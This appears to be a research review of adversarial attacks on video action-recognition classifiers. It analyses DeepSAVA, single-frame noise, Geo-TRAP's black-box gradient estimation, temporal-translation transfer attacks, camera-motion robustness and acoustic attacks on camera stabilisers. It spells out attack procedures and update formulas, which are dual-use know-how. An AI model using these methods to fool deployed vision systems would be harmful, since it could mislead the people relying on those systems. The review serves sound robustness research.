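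The success rates for different classifiers therefore refer to different sets of videos. Multiplying each classifier's original accuracy by the share of attacks that failed puts the results on a common scale. By this calculation, DeepSAVA with a chosen frame would reduce accuracy on UCF101 from 94.9% to 0.1% for I3D, from 71.2% to 21% for Inception-v3 and from 74% to 32% for the CNN+LSTM.

HMDB51 is a poor test of the combined attack on the CNN+LSTM. That classifier is so weak that noise in one frame already fools it on 95.2% of the videos it otherwise classifies correctly. Adding displacement can therefore raise the success rate by less than 5 points.

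### What displacement added to noise

Against I3D, the combined attack succeeded on 47.6% of UCF101 videos. Noise alone succeeded on 10.1% and displacement alone on 30.0%, so an attacker who tried each separately would succeed on at most 40.1%. The remaining 7.5% is therefore the smallest possible share of videos on which the attack worked only when the two changes were combined.

The evidence is weaker for the other two classifiers. On Inception-v3, the combination beat displacement alone by 5 points, but the confidence intervals overlap (67% to 71% for the combination, 58% to 70% for displacement). On the CNN+LSTM, the difference is 1 point, well within the intervals. Mu and colleagues conclude that all the experiments show the power of the combination, but these two show only that displacement matters about as much as noise or more.

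When the attack altered the first four frames instead of one, the rates on the CNN+LSTM rose to 91.3% for noise, 91.9% for displacement and 93.0% for the two combined. Altering three more frames raised the rates far more than adding a second kind of change.

For the noise-only results, Mu and colleagues apparently reused results from the attack by Wei and colleagues instead of running DeepSAVA with displacement switched off. The two sets of results are nearly identical, and on I3D both are 10.12% ± 1.19 points. The two attacks have different loss functions, which may explain some of the gap between 10.1% and 47.6%.

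### The effect of choosing the frame

Choosing the frame raised the success rate on I3D by 52 points, from 47.6% to 99.9%. Adding displacement to noise had raised it by 37 points. Choosing the frame added less than 2 points for the other two classifiers on UCF101.

Mu and colleagues found that the search usually picked an early frame for the CNN+LSTM, so it could improve only slightly on altering the first frame. For I3D and Inception-v3, the best position varied from video to video.

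The most serious gap in the ablation, which adds the parts of the attack one at a time, is that it has no run with noise alone on the chosen frame. The published figures are consistent with noise alone fooling I3D on 50% of videos, in which case displacement would account for half of the final result. They are also consistent with noise alone reaching 99%, in which case displacement would add almost nothing once the right frame was chosen.

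### Noise alone on a well-chosen frame

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, ran a test much like the missing one a year before DeepSAVA. They used repeated gradient-sign steps to add noise to a single frame of 32-frame clips from 4,000 Kinetics-400 videos, and compared every frame position. They attacked versions of I3D and SlowFast, as well as ir-CSN, which separates its 3D filters into steps that need less computation.

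I3D was far easier to fool at every fourth frame, from the 3rd to the 31st. Hwang and colleagues trace this to the network's first layers. The first layer processes five frames at a time and moves forward two frames at each step, and the next layer keeps half of the results, so 32 frames become 8 sets of features. The first layer's weights for the five frames have average magnitudes of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so its output depends mostly on the last frame. Noise does great damage in a frame that the network samples with a high weight, but little in the frame before it.

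SlowFast had a similar pattern. Its slow pathway takes only every fourth frame, and those frames were more vulnerable because both pathways use them. In ir-CSN, whose first layers treat all frames evenly, a frame's position mattered much less.

The success rates below are for the attack with noise on the weakest frame. The budget is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

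| Classifier | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

Noise alone can therefore fool a version of I3D almost every time if the attacker picks the right frame. This suggests that the choice of frame, rather than displacement, probably explains most of DeepSAVA's 99.9%. However, Hwang and colleagues used an I3D network built on a ResNet-50 and trained on Kinetics-400, while the DeepSAVA code uses one built on an Inception network, whose weak frames may follow a different pattern.

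The budgets are also hard to compare. Noise of 2 steps on every value of a 224 by 224 frame has a Euclidean length of 3.0 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but 6.1 if they run from −1 to 1. Mu and colleagues allow a length of 4 for one altered frame but don't state which scale they use, so the weakest noise in the table could be above or below their limit.

Hwang and colleagues also tested whether people notice the altered frame, which Mu and colleagues did not. Fifteen participants watched the original and altered versions of a clip for three seconds each, separated by a grey image, and said whether they saw a difference. The 48 altered clips came from four videos. Participants reported a difference less often for altered clips than for pairs of identical clips, even though they easily noticed the stronger noise when they saw the altered frame as a still picture. This is good evidence that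 faint noise in one frame goes unnoticed at normal speed. The test did not include displacement, which can make the picture jump.

### Why equal iterations are not equal distortion

In the main comparison, Mu and colleagues gave every attack the same limit of 100 iterations and the same learning rate. But an Adam step of 0.01 changes the noise by 0.01 everywhere in the frame, while the effect of changing a shift by the same amount depends on the contrast at each point. DeepSAVA also updates both the noise and the shifts in each iteration, while the noise attack updates only the noise.

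A second experiment makes it possible to estimate the difference. Mu and colleagues measured the average distortion of each attack, with a maximum norm of 0.1 and a minimum SSIM of 0.92. They counted each failed attack at the maximum distortion. If f is the success rate, d the average distortion of the successful videos and D the maximum, the published figure is

$$f\,d + (1-f)\,D$$

For the noise attack on the CNN+LSTM, the published norm is 0.054 with a success rate of 54.3%, so 0.054 = 0.543 × d + 0.457 × 0.1, and d is 0.015. For DeepSAVA on the same frame, the published norm is 0.077 with a success rate of 56.9%, so d is 0.060. The same calculation gives the other values in the table:

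| Classifier | Attack on the first frame | Success rate | Norm of successful videos | SSIM loss of successful videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | Noise | 54.3% | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| CNN+LSTM | DeepSAVA | 56.9% | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| I3D | Noise | 11.2% | about 0.03 | about 0.07 |
| I3D | DeepSAVA | 48.8% | 0.071 | 0.027 |

On the CNN+LSTM, DeepSAVA's success rate was less than 3 points higher than the noise attack's, but it distorted the frame about four times as much by both norm and SSIM loss. On I3D, DeepSAVA had a higher norm than the noise attack but a lower SSIM loss. The noise attack's figures for I3D are rough because few of those attacks succeeded.

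The limit of 100 iterations also stopped the noise attack early. On I3D, its successful attacks needed 44 iterations on average, compared with 12 for DeepSAVA on the same frame. With up to 500 iterations and a norm budget of 0.1, the noise attack's success rate on I3D was 60%, compared with 10.1% in the main comparison. Extra iterations hardly helped DeepSAVA, which reached 50% after 30 iterations and 52.9% after 100 in a separate test on I3D. The main comparison on I3D therefore mostly measures how quickly each attack succeeds.

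### Equal budgets

Mu and colleagues also compared the attacks under fixed limits on distortion, which is a fairer test. They allowed up to 500 iterations and altered one frame of each UCF101 video. These are the success rates on I3D:

| Budget | Noise, first frame | DeepSAVA, first frame | DeepSAVA, chosen frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm 0.08 | 40.5% | 48.1% | 88.6% |
| Norm 0.09 | 41.8% | 54.4% | 93.7% |
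| Norm 0.10 | 60.0% | 58.2% | 91.3% |
| SSIM 0.98 | 8.1% | 16.6% | 35.4% |
| SSIM 0.96 | 10.1% | 51.9% | 96.2% |
| SSIM 0.94 | 12.9% | 66.2% | 97.5% |

At an SSIM of 0.96, DeepSAVA reached 96.2% and the noise attack 10.1%. Slightly more than half of this gap comes from the choice of frame, because DeepSAVA reached only 51.9% on the frame the noise attack used.

With the same frame, the combined attack's advantage depends on the measure. It leads by 8, 42 and 53 points under the SSIM budgets. Under the norm budgets, it leads by 8 and 13 points, then trails by 2. Each attack does better under the measure it is designed to keep low. The noise attack reduces the norm regardless of where the noise falls. With an SSIM penalty, it could move the noise to strong edges, where noise lowers SSIM much less. Mu and colleagues did not test this, so the lead under SSIM budgets reflects both displacement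 and a better-matched penalty.

DeepSAVA's success depends heavily on how much distortion is permitted. Under the strictest SSIM budget, 0.98, the attack fooled I3D on only 35.4% of videos, even with the frame chosen. The 99.9% figure comes from the experiment in which only the number of iterations limited distortion.

On the CNN+LSTM, the advantage disappears:

| Budget | Noise, first frame | DeepSAVA, first frame | DeepSAVA, chosen frame |
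|---|---|---|---|
| Norm 0.08 | 55.7% | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| Norm 0.10 | 58.6% | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| SSIM 0.96 | 50.0% | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| SSIM 0.94 | 52.9% | 52.9% | 52.9% |

The noise attack did at least as well under every budget, but the differences are small. If the total is 70 videos, 50.0% against 47.1% means 35 videos against 33, and the largest gap is five videos. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the noise attack sometimes had the higher success rate here and point out that theirs was faster. At an SSIM of 0.96, their attack took 5,131 seconds in total and the noise attack took 15,120, but at a norm of 0.10 theirs took only about a tenth less time.

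The DeepSAVA paper includes no comparison with fixed budgets for Inception-v3 or for HMDB51. The combined attack was therefore tested fairly on only two classifiers and one dataset, and DeepSAVA did clearly better on only one of the two classifiers.

### Transfer to other classifiers

Mu and colleagues tested whether DeepSAVA's videos also fool models they were not made for. They altered seven frames per video and tried the results on I3D, Inception-v3 and three recurrent networks: the LSTM, a GRU and a vanilla RNN, a simpler type without a long memory.

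DeepSAVA's videos transferred from the LSTM to the GRU in 85.3% of cases, compared with 64.4% for noise alone, but from I3D to the LSTM in only 10.1%. These directions assume that the rows of the results table name the model each video was made for and the columns name the model it was tested on, according to the table's description.

The discussion in the same paper contradicts that description. Mu and colleagues write that I3D was the hardest model to fool with videos made for another, and the vanilla RNN the easiest. They also write that videos made for the CNNs transferred better to recurrent networks than the reverse. All three statements are true of the numbers only if the rows name the model under test. On this more likely reading, the main results are:

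| Made for | Tested on | Noise | DeepSAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | LSTM | 64.4% | 85.3% |
| LSTM | GRU | 79.3% | 84.8% |
| I3D | LSTM | 53.5% | 54.6% |
| LSTM | Inception-v3 | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| LSTM | I3D | 6.6% | 10.1% |
| Inception-v3 | I3D | 13.0% | 14.1% |

On either reading, DeepSAVA's videos transferred at least as well as the noise attack's between every pair of models. The largest lead was 21 points, between the GRU and the LSTM, and the median across all 20 pairs was about 3.5 points. Mu and colleagues did not hold distortion equal in this experiment, so stronger changes to the frames could explain a lead of that size.

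The high transfer rates between the recurrent networks are less impressive because all three networks get their features from the same Inception-v3 network. A video that corrupts those features for one network corrupts them for the others. An attacker who doesn't know the target's feature extractor faces a harder task, closer to transferring the attack from the LSTM to I3D.

The lowest rates may not be evidence of transfer. Inception-v3 mislabels about 29% of UCF101 videos without an attack, and I3D about 5%. Mu and colleagues do not say whether they removed videos that the second model already got wrong. If they didn't, the 24.4% rate on Inception-v3 could be mostly ordinary mistakes.

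### Independent tests

No other research group appears to have published a replication of DeepSAVA. The 2024 journal version, which reports success rates of 99.5% to 100% on I3D, has the same four authors as the original.

With the noise attack used for comparison, Mu and colleagues obtained 52.8% on the CNN+LSTM with one altered frame and 91.3% with four. Wei and colleagues had independently reported 59.7% and 91.8% for the same type of network, so the comparison was reasonably faithful there.

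The noise attack may have been too weak on I3D. When Hwang and colleagues ran the attack of Wei and colleagues against their own version of I3D, it succeeded on 81% of videos, compared with the 10.1% that Mu and colleagues report. The network and the dataset differ, and Hwang and colleagues don't state how many frames they let the attack alter. If it was more than one, much of the gap would be unsurprising. Still, 10.1% should not be treated as a general measure of how well noise works against I3D.

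Researchers still attack I3D, so the lack of a replication isn't due to a lack of interest in the target. *FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested a black-box attack on I3D and one other standard classifier, using 100 videos from each dataset that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. Its main comparison covers four earlier attacks, but not DeepSAVA.

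## Attacks that rotate and scale the noise instead of the video

*Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (Li, Aich et al., 2021) introduces Geo-TRAP, a black-box attack that applies geometric transformations to noise instead of the video. The video's pixels stay in place. The attack generates a pattern of random noise, shifts and resizes it differently for each frame, and uses the result to find noise that would fool the classifier. The attacked video is the original plus noise that changes no value by more than 10 steps out of 255. Geo-TRAP's results therefore don't show how classifiers handle a rotated or zoomed video.

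### Estimating a gradient from queries

A black-box attacker can't calculate the gradient but can estimate it by changing the video and seeing how the classifier's scores change. The most direct way is to change one value at a time. A clip of 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours has 602,112 values, so a single estimate would take more than 600,000 queries.

The attacker can use fewer queries by testing a random pattern that covers the whole clip. The attacker adds the pattern faintly to the video and queries the model, then subtracts it from the original video and queries again. If the correct label scores higher when the pattern is added, the gradient points more towards the pattern than away from it.

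Two queries reveal little, however, because a random pattern is almost unrelated to the true gradient. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones. With 602,112 dimensions, a random pattern's average similarity to the true gradient is about 0.001, even after the attacker learns whether to add or subtract the pattern. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* describes random exploration as potentially "extremely inefficient" for this reason. The 2019 paper also tests patterns taken from a white-box attack on an image classifier.

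*Motion-Excited Sampler* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) instead builds the patterns from the video's own motion. The attack draws random noise and measures how far each part of the picture moves between frames. Each pixel then gets the noise value stored at the position whose coordinates match its movement. For example, if the content at position (1, 1) moves by (4, 5), the pixel at (1, 1) gets the noise value stored at (4, 5). All pixels with the same movement therefore get the same value, so the noise forms blocks. Geo-TRAP keeps this gradient-estimation procedure but makes its patterns differently.

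### One iteration of Geo-TRAP

Geo-TRAP starts with the unaltered video and repeats these steps:

1. It draws one frame of random noise.
2. For each frame of the video, it draws a random scale, horizontal shift and vertical shift.
3. It applies each frame's transformation to the same noise, which gives a pattern π as long as the video.
4. It queries the model twice, with π pushing the current gradient estimate g in opposite directions.
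5. It uses the difference between the two results to update g.
6. It moves every pixel value by a fixed step according to the sign of g, then clips any change larger than 10.

The standard version does not rotate the noise, although Li and colleagues also tested versions that do.

For an untargeted attack, the loss L measures the lead of the correct label over its closest rival, so here the attacker wants to lower the loss. Calculating it requires the classifier's probabilities, so the attack would not work as described on a service that returns only a label. If x is the current video, and ε and δ are small constants, the update is

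$$\Delta = \frac{L\bigl(x+\epsilon(g-\delta\pi)\bigr)-L\bigl(x+\epsilon(g+\delta\pi)\bigr)}{\epsilon\,\delta}\,\pi, \qquad g \leftarrow g-\eta\Delta$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the loss is 0.62 with π added and 0.60 with π subtracted. Geo-TRAP uses the settings of Zhang and colleagues, where ε, δ and η are all 0.1. Δ is then −2π, and the update adds 0.2π to g. This moves the estimate towards π, the direction in which the loss rises, and the attack then steps in the opposite direction. The paper's pseudocode has the two losses in the opposite order, which would move the estimate the wrong way.

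Each step changes a pixel's value by 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 6 levels out of 255, so two steps in the same direction reach the limit of 10 levels.

The saving comes from reusing one frame of noise:

| Numbers to draw for 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels | Total |
|---|---|
| Separate noise for every frame | 602,112 |
| One noise frame, repeated unchanged | 37,632 |
| One noise frame, with 3 transformation parameters per video frame | 37,680 |
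| One noise frame, with 6 affine parameters per video frame | 37,728 |

Geo-TRAP with three parameters searches a space about a sixteenth as large as the full one. Each pattern is restricted in this way, but the final noise builds up from many patterns, and the sign step pushes most values to the limit. In their supplement, Li and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic version of the mean squared error. For attacks on C3D with Jester, the worst frame of each video averaged 28.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 9.8 levels out of the permitted 10.

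### Results against the motion-based attack

Li and colleagues attacked C3D, SlowFast, I3D and TPN (temporal pyramid network), which combines features that capture fast and slow actions. They used one video from each UCF101 class and four from each Jester class, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. An untargeted attack could use up to 60,000 queries. The table compares Geo-TRAP with the motion-based attack of Zhang and colleagues under the same noise budget.

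| Dataset and classifier | Queries, motion-based | Queries, Geo-TRAP | Success, motion-based | Success, Geo-TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jester, C3D | 4,549 | 1,602 | 99.0% | 100% |
| Jester, SlowFast | 1,906 | 521 | 100% | 100% |
| Jester, TPN | 6,269 | 3,315 | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| Jester, I3D | 3,029 | 1,599 | 99.4% | 100% |
| UCF101, C3D | 14,336 | 11,490 | 81.6% | 86.2% |
| UCF101, SlowFast | 4,673 | 1,547 | 97.2% | 98.8% |
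| UCF101, TPN | 20,369 | 17,716 | 75.8% | 76.1% |
| UCF101, I3D | 7,400 | 4,887 | 94.4% | 97.4% |

Geo-TRAP needed fewer queries in every case, just over 45% fewer on average. Its advantage in success rate was much smaller. The largest difference, on C3D with UCF101, was about five videos out of 101.

Li and colleagues' averages include failed attacks, some of which must have stopped before the full 60,000 queries. If every failure had used all 60,000, the 7.6% of attacks that failed on TPN with Jester would alone have added 4,560 queries to the average, which is more than the reported average of 3,315.

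Targeted attacks needed far more queries and were allowed up to 200,000. On C3D with Jester, Geo-TRAP succeeded on every video with an average of 6,198 queries, compared with 26,704 for the motion-based attack. On TPN with UCF101, Geo-TRAP averaged 141,629 queries and succeeded on only 40.0% of videos, while the motion-based attack succeeded on 31.6%.

Li and colleagues ran one targeted experiment on I3D with Jester five times, using a looser budget of 16 levels. Geo-TRAP's average ranged from 5,758 to 11,782 queries across the runs, while the motion-based attack's average ranged from 20,290 to 25,312. Single figures such as 521 are therefore uncertain, but in this experiment the gap between the attacks was much larger than the variation between runs.

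An older attack that alters only selected frames and regions sometimes used fewer queries than Geo-TRAP. On C3D with UCF101, it averaged 5,206 queries but succeeded on only 70.2% of videos. Li and colleagues found that its gradient estimate could fall to zero, and the attack then stopped making queries. They also set no noise budget for the attack, so its results are hard to compare with Geo-TRAP's.

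Geo-TRAP has a smaller lead in a later comparison by Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, which covers four classifiers on UCF101 and HMDB51. Geo-TRAP used only 7% to 27% fewer queries than the motion-based attack across the eight cases. AstFocus, a 2023 attack that concentrates on important frames and regions, used fewer queries than Geo-TRAP and had a higher success rate in all eight. On SlowFast with UCF101, AstFocus averaged 1,435 queries with 93% success, compared with 4,334 and 84% for Geo-TRAP. Ramesh Babu and colleagues set a limit of 10,000 queries, but some averages in their table exceed it, so the results may not all come from runs under the same conditions.

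### Why scaling the noise helps

In their supplement, Li and colleagues also compared five kinds of transformation. These are the average query counts for untargeted attacks on Jester:

| Transformation of the noise | C3D | SlowFast | TPN | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 3,340 | 1,316 | 5,305 | 3,943 |
| Scaling | 1,407 | 325 | 3,574 | 1,239 |
| Translation and scaling | 1,602 | 521 | 3,315 | 1,599 |
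| Translation, scaling and rotation | 1,621 | 532 | 3,746 | 1,629 |
| Full affine | 2,716 | 1,057 | 4,579 | 2,679 |

Li and colleagues believe that Geo-TRAP works because noise structured over time disrupts the motion that the classifier relies on. They think translation and scaling let the noise vary enough to do this, and that more parameters only enlarge the search.

The size of the search can't explain the difference. A full affine transformation adds 48 numbers to 37,680, an increase of about 0.1%, but it raised the query count on C3D by 70%. Repeating the same noise in every frame makes the search even smaller, yet it gave worse results. For targeted attacks on UCF101, the average cosine similarity to the true gradient in the first iteration was:

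| Pattern | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Separate noise for every frame | 0.00095 |
| Same noise in every frame | 0.00078 |
| Motion-based noise | 0.00146 |
| Geo-TRAP | 0.00257 |

Separate noise for each frame matched the true gradient about as well as chance predicts. If the gradient were the same in all 16 frames, repeating the noise would have raised the similarity to about 0.004. The similarity didn't rise at all, so the gradient must differ greatly from frame to frame. Searching fewer patterns helps only if those patterns resemble the gradient more closely.

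Some evidence supports the motion explanation. In targeted attacks, Geo-TRAP used an average of 60% fewer queries on Jester, where motion determines the label, but only 29% fewer on UCF101. But attacks fail more often on UCF101, and a failed attack can use up its query limit under either method, which makes the difference between the methods look smaller there.

As further evidence, Zhang and colleagues replaced the video's motion with two artificial maps that covered the same moving areas but contained false movements. On I3D with Kinetics-400, the attack needed 3,089 queries with the real motion and 8,610 or 10,250 with the artificial maps. They also trained a separate network to recognise actions from optical flow, an estimate of each pixel's movement between frames. Its accuracy on Something-Something V2 was 40.6% with flow from the original videos and 12.4% with flow from the attacked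 ones.

Neither experiment isolates motion as the cause. The false maps gave neighbouring pixels different values, so they also destroyed the blocks in the noise. The flow experiment did not include videos with ordinary noise, which might disturb the flow just as much.

The results for separate transformations are also evidence against the motion explanation. Translation is the simplest way to make noise move, but on its own it needed the most queries in all 12 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack type that Li and colleagues report. Scaling alone needed fewer queries than translation and scaling together in 9 of the 12. Geo-TRAP also draws each frame's parameters independently, so the noise jumps between unrelated sizes and positions instead of moving smoothly.

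A better explanation may be that scaling can make the noise coarser. Doubling a pattern's width and height spreads each noise value over four pixels. Geo-TRAP draws the scale from a standard normal distribution, so by the paper's formula it enlarges the noise in about a third of the frames. In the others it shrinks the noise, which then covers only part of the frame. Ramesh Babu and colleagues describe an earlier attack on photographs that estimates one gradient per patch, because nearby pixels tend to be similar. If neighbouring pixels also have similar gradients, enlarged noise should match the true gradient better than fine noise does. This would explain why scaling helps and translation doesn't, and why the blocks in the motion-based noise help too.

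Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. A direct test would run the attack with coarse noise drawn independently for each frame. If this version needed about as few queries as Geo-TRAP, the benefit would come from the noise's coarseness, not its motion.

### Attacking transformed copies

Attackers also use transformations to help noise made for a substitute model transfer to the target. Such noise often fails because it exploits details that only the substitute responds to. The attacker therefore transforms copies of the input, calculates the gradient for each copy on the substitute, and averages the gradients. The final video contains the noise but none of the transformations. Attacks on photographs do this with shifted copies, and a related method randomly resizes and pads the picture at every step.

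Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, applied the idea to time. To check whether classifiers rely on the same frames, they first ranked the frames of 400 Kinetics-400 clips by importance to each of six models, and found little correlation between the models' rankings. Noise that depends heavily on the frames most important to the substitute is therefore likely to miss the frames that matter to the target.

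Their attack shifts the clip by up to seven frames in either direction, which gives 15 versions including the original. It then calculates

$$g=\sum_{i=-7}^{7} w_i\,T_{-i}\bigl(\nabla J(T_i(x))\bigr)$$

where x is the current altered video, J is the loss that the attacker wants to raise, and T with subscript i shifts a clip by i frames. The attack shifts each gradient back before adding it, so that every gradient lines up with the original frames. The weights w are largest for small shifts. The unshifted clip has a weight of about 17%, and a clip shifted by seven frames has about 0.2%. Each step requires 15 gradient calculations instead of one.

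The noise could change any value by up to 16 levels, more than Geo-TRAP allows. The table gives average success rates against models other than the substitute, on videos that all the models had labelled correctly.

| Attack on the substitute | UCF101 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| One step, copies shifted in space | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| One step, copies shifted in space and time | 52.5% | 63.2% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 33.6% | 40.6% |
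| Ten steps with momentum, copies shifted in time | 44.8% | 63.5% |

With momentum, each step also follows the direction of earlier steps. Shifting in time improved both attacks, but the averages include targets closely related to the substitute, such as the 50-layer version of a 101-layer substitute. The gain also depends on the substitute, and was less than one percentage point for one-step noise made on TPN and tested on a SlowFast network.

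Averaging over shifted clips doesn't guarantee good transfer, which was much weaker in a newer test. In *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked models in which a router chooses one of several subnetworks for each clip. Noise made with temporal translation on a 3D ResNet version left a SlowFast version with 94.3% accuracy, while an ordinary iterative attack left it with 95.0%. Across all six pairs of different models, temporal translation lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points more than the ordinary attack. An attack designed for these models reduced the SlowFast version's accuracy to 81.8%.

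Transformed copies can also help the noise survive changes to the video. *A Robust Adversarial Example Attack Based on Video Augmentation* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes video transformations in the loss, so that the optimisation favours noise that still works after the video has changed. *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* (2025) describes a later transfer attack that uses a non-geometric transformation, mixing each frame with a background from another category of video. It also adds a loss term that encourages similar gradients in nearby frames.

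The table summarises how the main attacks use transformations.

| Attack | What the attacker transforms | What the attacker limits | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and translation by grid search | The whole picture | Angle and distance | The target's outputs |
| DeepSAVA | Pixels in selected frames, before adding noise | SSIM loss, norm or number of steps | The target's gradients |
| Motion-based attack | Noise patterns, using the video's motion | Largest change in any pixel value | The target's scores |
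| Geo-TRAP | Noise patterns, by random shifts and scaling | Largest change in any pixel value | The target's scores |
| Temporal translation | Temporary copies of the clip, by shifts in time | Largest change in any pixel value | A substitute's gradients |

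## Camera movement and video compression

Mu and colleagues justify pixel displacement by pointing to cameras that shake, vibrate or rotate. They also claim that displacement survives video compression better than noise does. The camera argument could mean that ordinary movement causes errors by chance, that an attacker could fool a classifier by moving a real camera, or that an attack made in software looks like ordinary movement. Researchers have measured the errors from random movement, but nobody seems to have published an attack that fools a video classifier by moving the camera, or a comparison of DeepSAVA's frames with real camera shake.

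### Random camera movement

Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, tested six classifiers on 18 kinds of disturbance, each at five levels of severity. Three of them imitate camera movement:

- Static rotation turns every frame by the same angle, as a tilted camera would.
- Variable rotation turns each frame by its own random angle.
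- Translation imitates shaking by cutting a window of 224 by 224 pixels from a 256-pixel frame, at a position that varies over time.

The table shows the accuracy loss in percentage points, averaged over the five levels, for the four classifiers tested on both Kinetics-400 and Something-Something V2 (SSv2). X3D is a small, efficient 3D convolutional network.

| Classifier | Kinetics, static rotation | Kinetics, variable rotation | Kinetics, translation | SSv2, static rotation | SSv2, variable rotation | SSv2, translation |
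|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 25 | 5 | 3 | 16 | 44 | 5 |
| SlowFast | 23 | 13 | 8 | 15 | 56 | 4 |
| X3D | 22 | 10 | 5 | 17 | 37 | 4 |
| TimeSformer | 14 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 15 | 4 |

On Kinetics-400, static rotation did more harm than variable rotation. Schiappa and colleagues suggest that random angles leave some frames close to upright, which may be enough for a model to recognise the action. On SSv2, where motion matters more, variable rotation did far more harm than static rotation to the three convolutional networks. SlowFast's accuracy fell from about 62% to about 6%, judging by the absolute and relative losses they report.

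The false movement that variable rotation adds can't fully explain its effect on these networks. Translation also adds false movement, since the window can jump by up to 32 pixels between frames, but it lowered their SSv2 scores by only 4 or 5 points. Training on randomly cropped videos may have made the networks robust to shifts but not to rotations.

Losses were larger on UCF101, the dataset used in most of the DeepSAVA experiments. An I3D network pre-trained on Kinetics-400 lost 37 points under static rotation, 19 under variable rotation and 12 under translation. Pre-training can greatly reduce the loss. MViT, a video transformer, lost 35 points under translation when trained on UCF101 alone, but only 8 after pre-training.

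Ordinary movement can therefore cause many errors, but it is unclear how much movement this takes. Schiappa and colleagues state only that the angles increase from one severity level to the next. Some of the loss of accuracy may come from tilts that are rare in normal footage. All three disturbances also affect the whole video, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of a single displaced frame.

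They did not test a plain change of scale either. Their zoom blur, which smears the picture as if the camera were moving quickly towards an object, lowered accuracy on Kinetics-400 by 8 to 21 points. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested motion blur on videos from 200 Kinetics classes. The blur lowered the accuracy of eight classifiers by 11 to 22 points, and TimeSformer lost the least. The paper's 12 kinds of damage did not include rotation, translation or zoom.

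Schiappa and colleagues also collected 4,708 unaltered clips from YouTube that differ from normal UCF101 videos. One category of 992 clips includes shaky footage as well as upside-down videos, first-person views and recordings of television screens, so its results don't show the effect of shaking alone.

### Random and worst-case movement

These tests measure average accuracy, but an attacker looks for the most harmful movement. If a classifier mislabels a clip at only 1 of 50 equally likely camera angles, an ordinary tilt causes an error 2% of the time, while an attacker who can set the angle causes one every time. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments on photographs, the worst rotation for each image reduced accuracy about four times as much as a random rotation.

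A similar experiment on video would search for one smooth camera path per clip, with limits on its angle, shift and zoom. Without that search, the figures for random movement are only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve within the same range.

Optimised displacement is not always more harmful than random movement, because the limits on the two can differ. Plinskiy and colleagues found that stAdv, the displacement attack on single images, fooled their video classifiers on only 9.6% of correctly labelled videos, while noise added in repeated gradient-sign steps fooled them on 93.0%. The benchmark's stated limit for white-box attacks is a change of 8/255 in any pixel value. If this limit also applied to stAdv, the attack could barely move pixels at strong edges.

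### Moving a real camera

Moving the camera gives an attacker far less control over a video than DeepSAVA does. Turning a camera with a 60-degree field of view sideways by 1 degree moves the centre of a 224-pixel frame by about 3.4 pixels, and the rest of the picture moves with it. If the camera changes position, nearby objects shift more than distant ones. Many sensors also record the rows of a frame one after another, so fast movement can skew the picture. The scene and the camera's path determine all these shifts. DeepSAVA uses the classifier's gradients to set each pixel's shift, then adds noise that no camera movement would produce.

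A physical attacker also has less control over timing. At 25 frames per second, displacing only one frame would require moving the camera away within 0.04 seconds and back just as quickly. A knock would more likely disturb several frames in a row. DeepSAVA also calculates its changes for a finished clip, whereas someone moving a camera has to act before knowing exactly what it will record.

Attackers can still use sound to disturb a camera from outside. Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026), in *Giving AI a Headache*, attached a webcam to a loudspeaker and filmed 100 photographs on a monitor while playing tones of up to 200 hertz. They then ran YOLO11, a program that finds and names objects, on the recordings. Tones of 20–30 hertz and 155–180 hertz lowered the detection rate by nearly 10%, probably because the camera resonated at those frequencies. The attack needed no access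 to the model.

The detection rate was the share of detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, so a small loss of confidence could lower it without changing any label. The webcam was also fixed directly to the speaker, a much easier setup than playing sound at a camera across a room. At 25 frames per second, a 25-hertz vibration completes one cycle per frame, so it disturbs every frame while the sound lasts.

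Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Poltergeist, which aimed ultrasound at the motion sensors of image stabilisers and made object detectors fail almost every time. A stabiliser moves the lens or sensor to cancel shaking, so false sensor readings cause unwanted movement. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) simulates this effect to attack programs that follow several objects, and reports that optical stabilisers can shift the image by at most about 1% to 3% of its width. That is about 2 to 7 pixels in a 224-pixel frame. The main visible effect is blur, because the sensor keeps swinging during the exposure and spends most of that time near the two ends of its path.

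The attack in *Banshee* (2026) gives more control over direction. It targets visual tracking systems whose camera sits on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps it steady. Sound corrupts the gyroscope's readings, and the mount turns the camera to compensate for movement that never happened. The attacker first measures how the mount responds to different frequencies and volumes, then adjusts the timing of the sound during the attack to steer the camera. This moves the whole view but can't bend the outline of one object.

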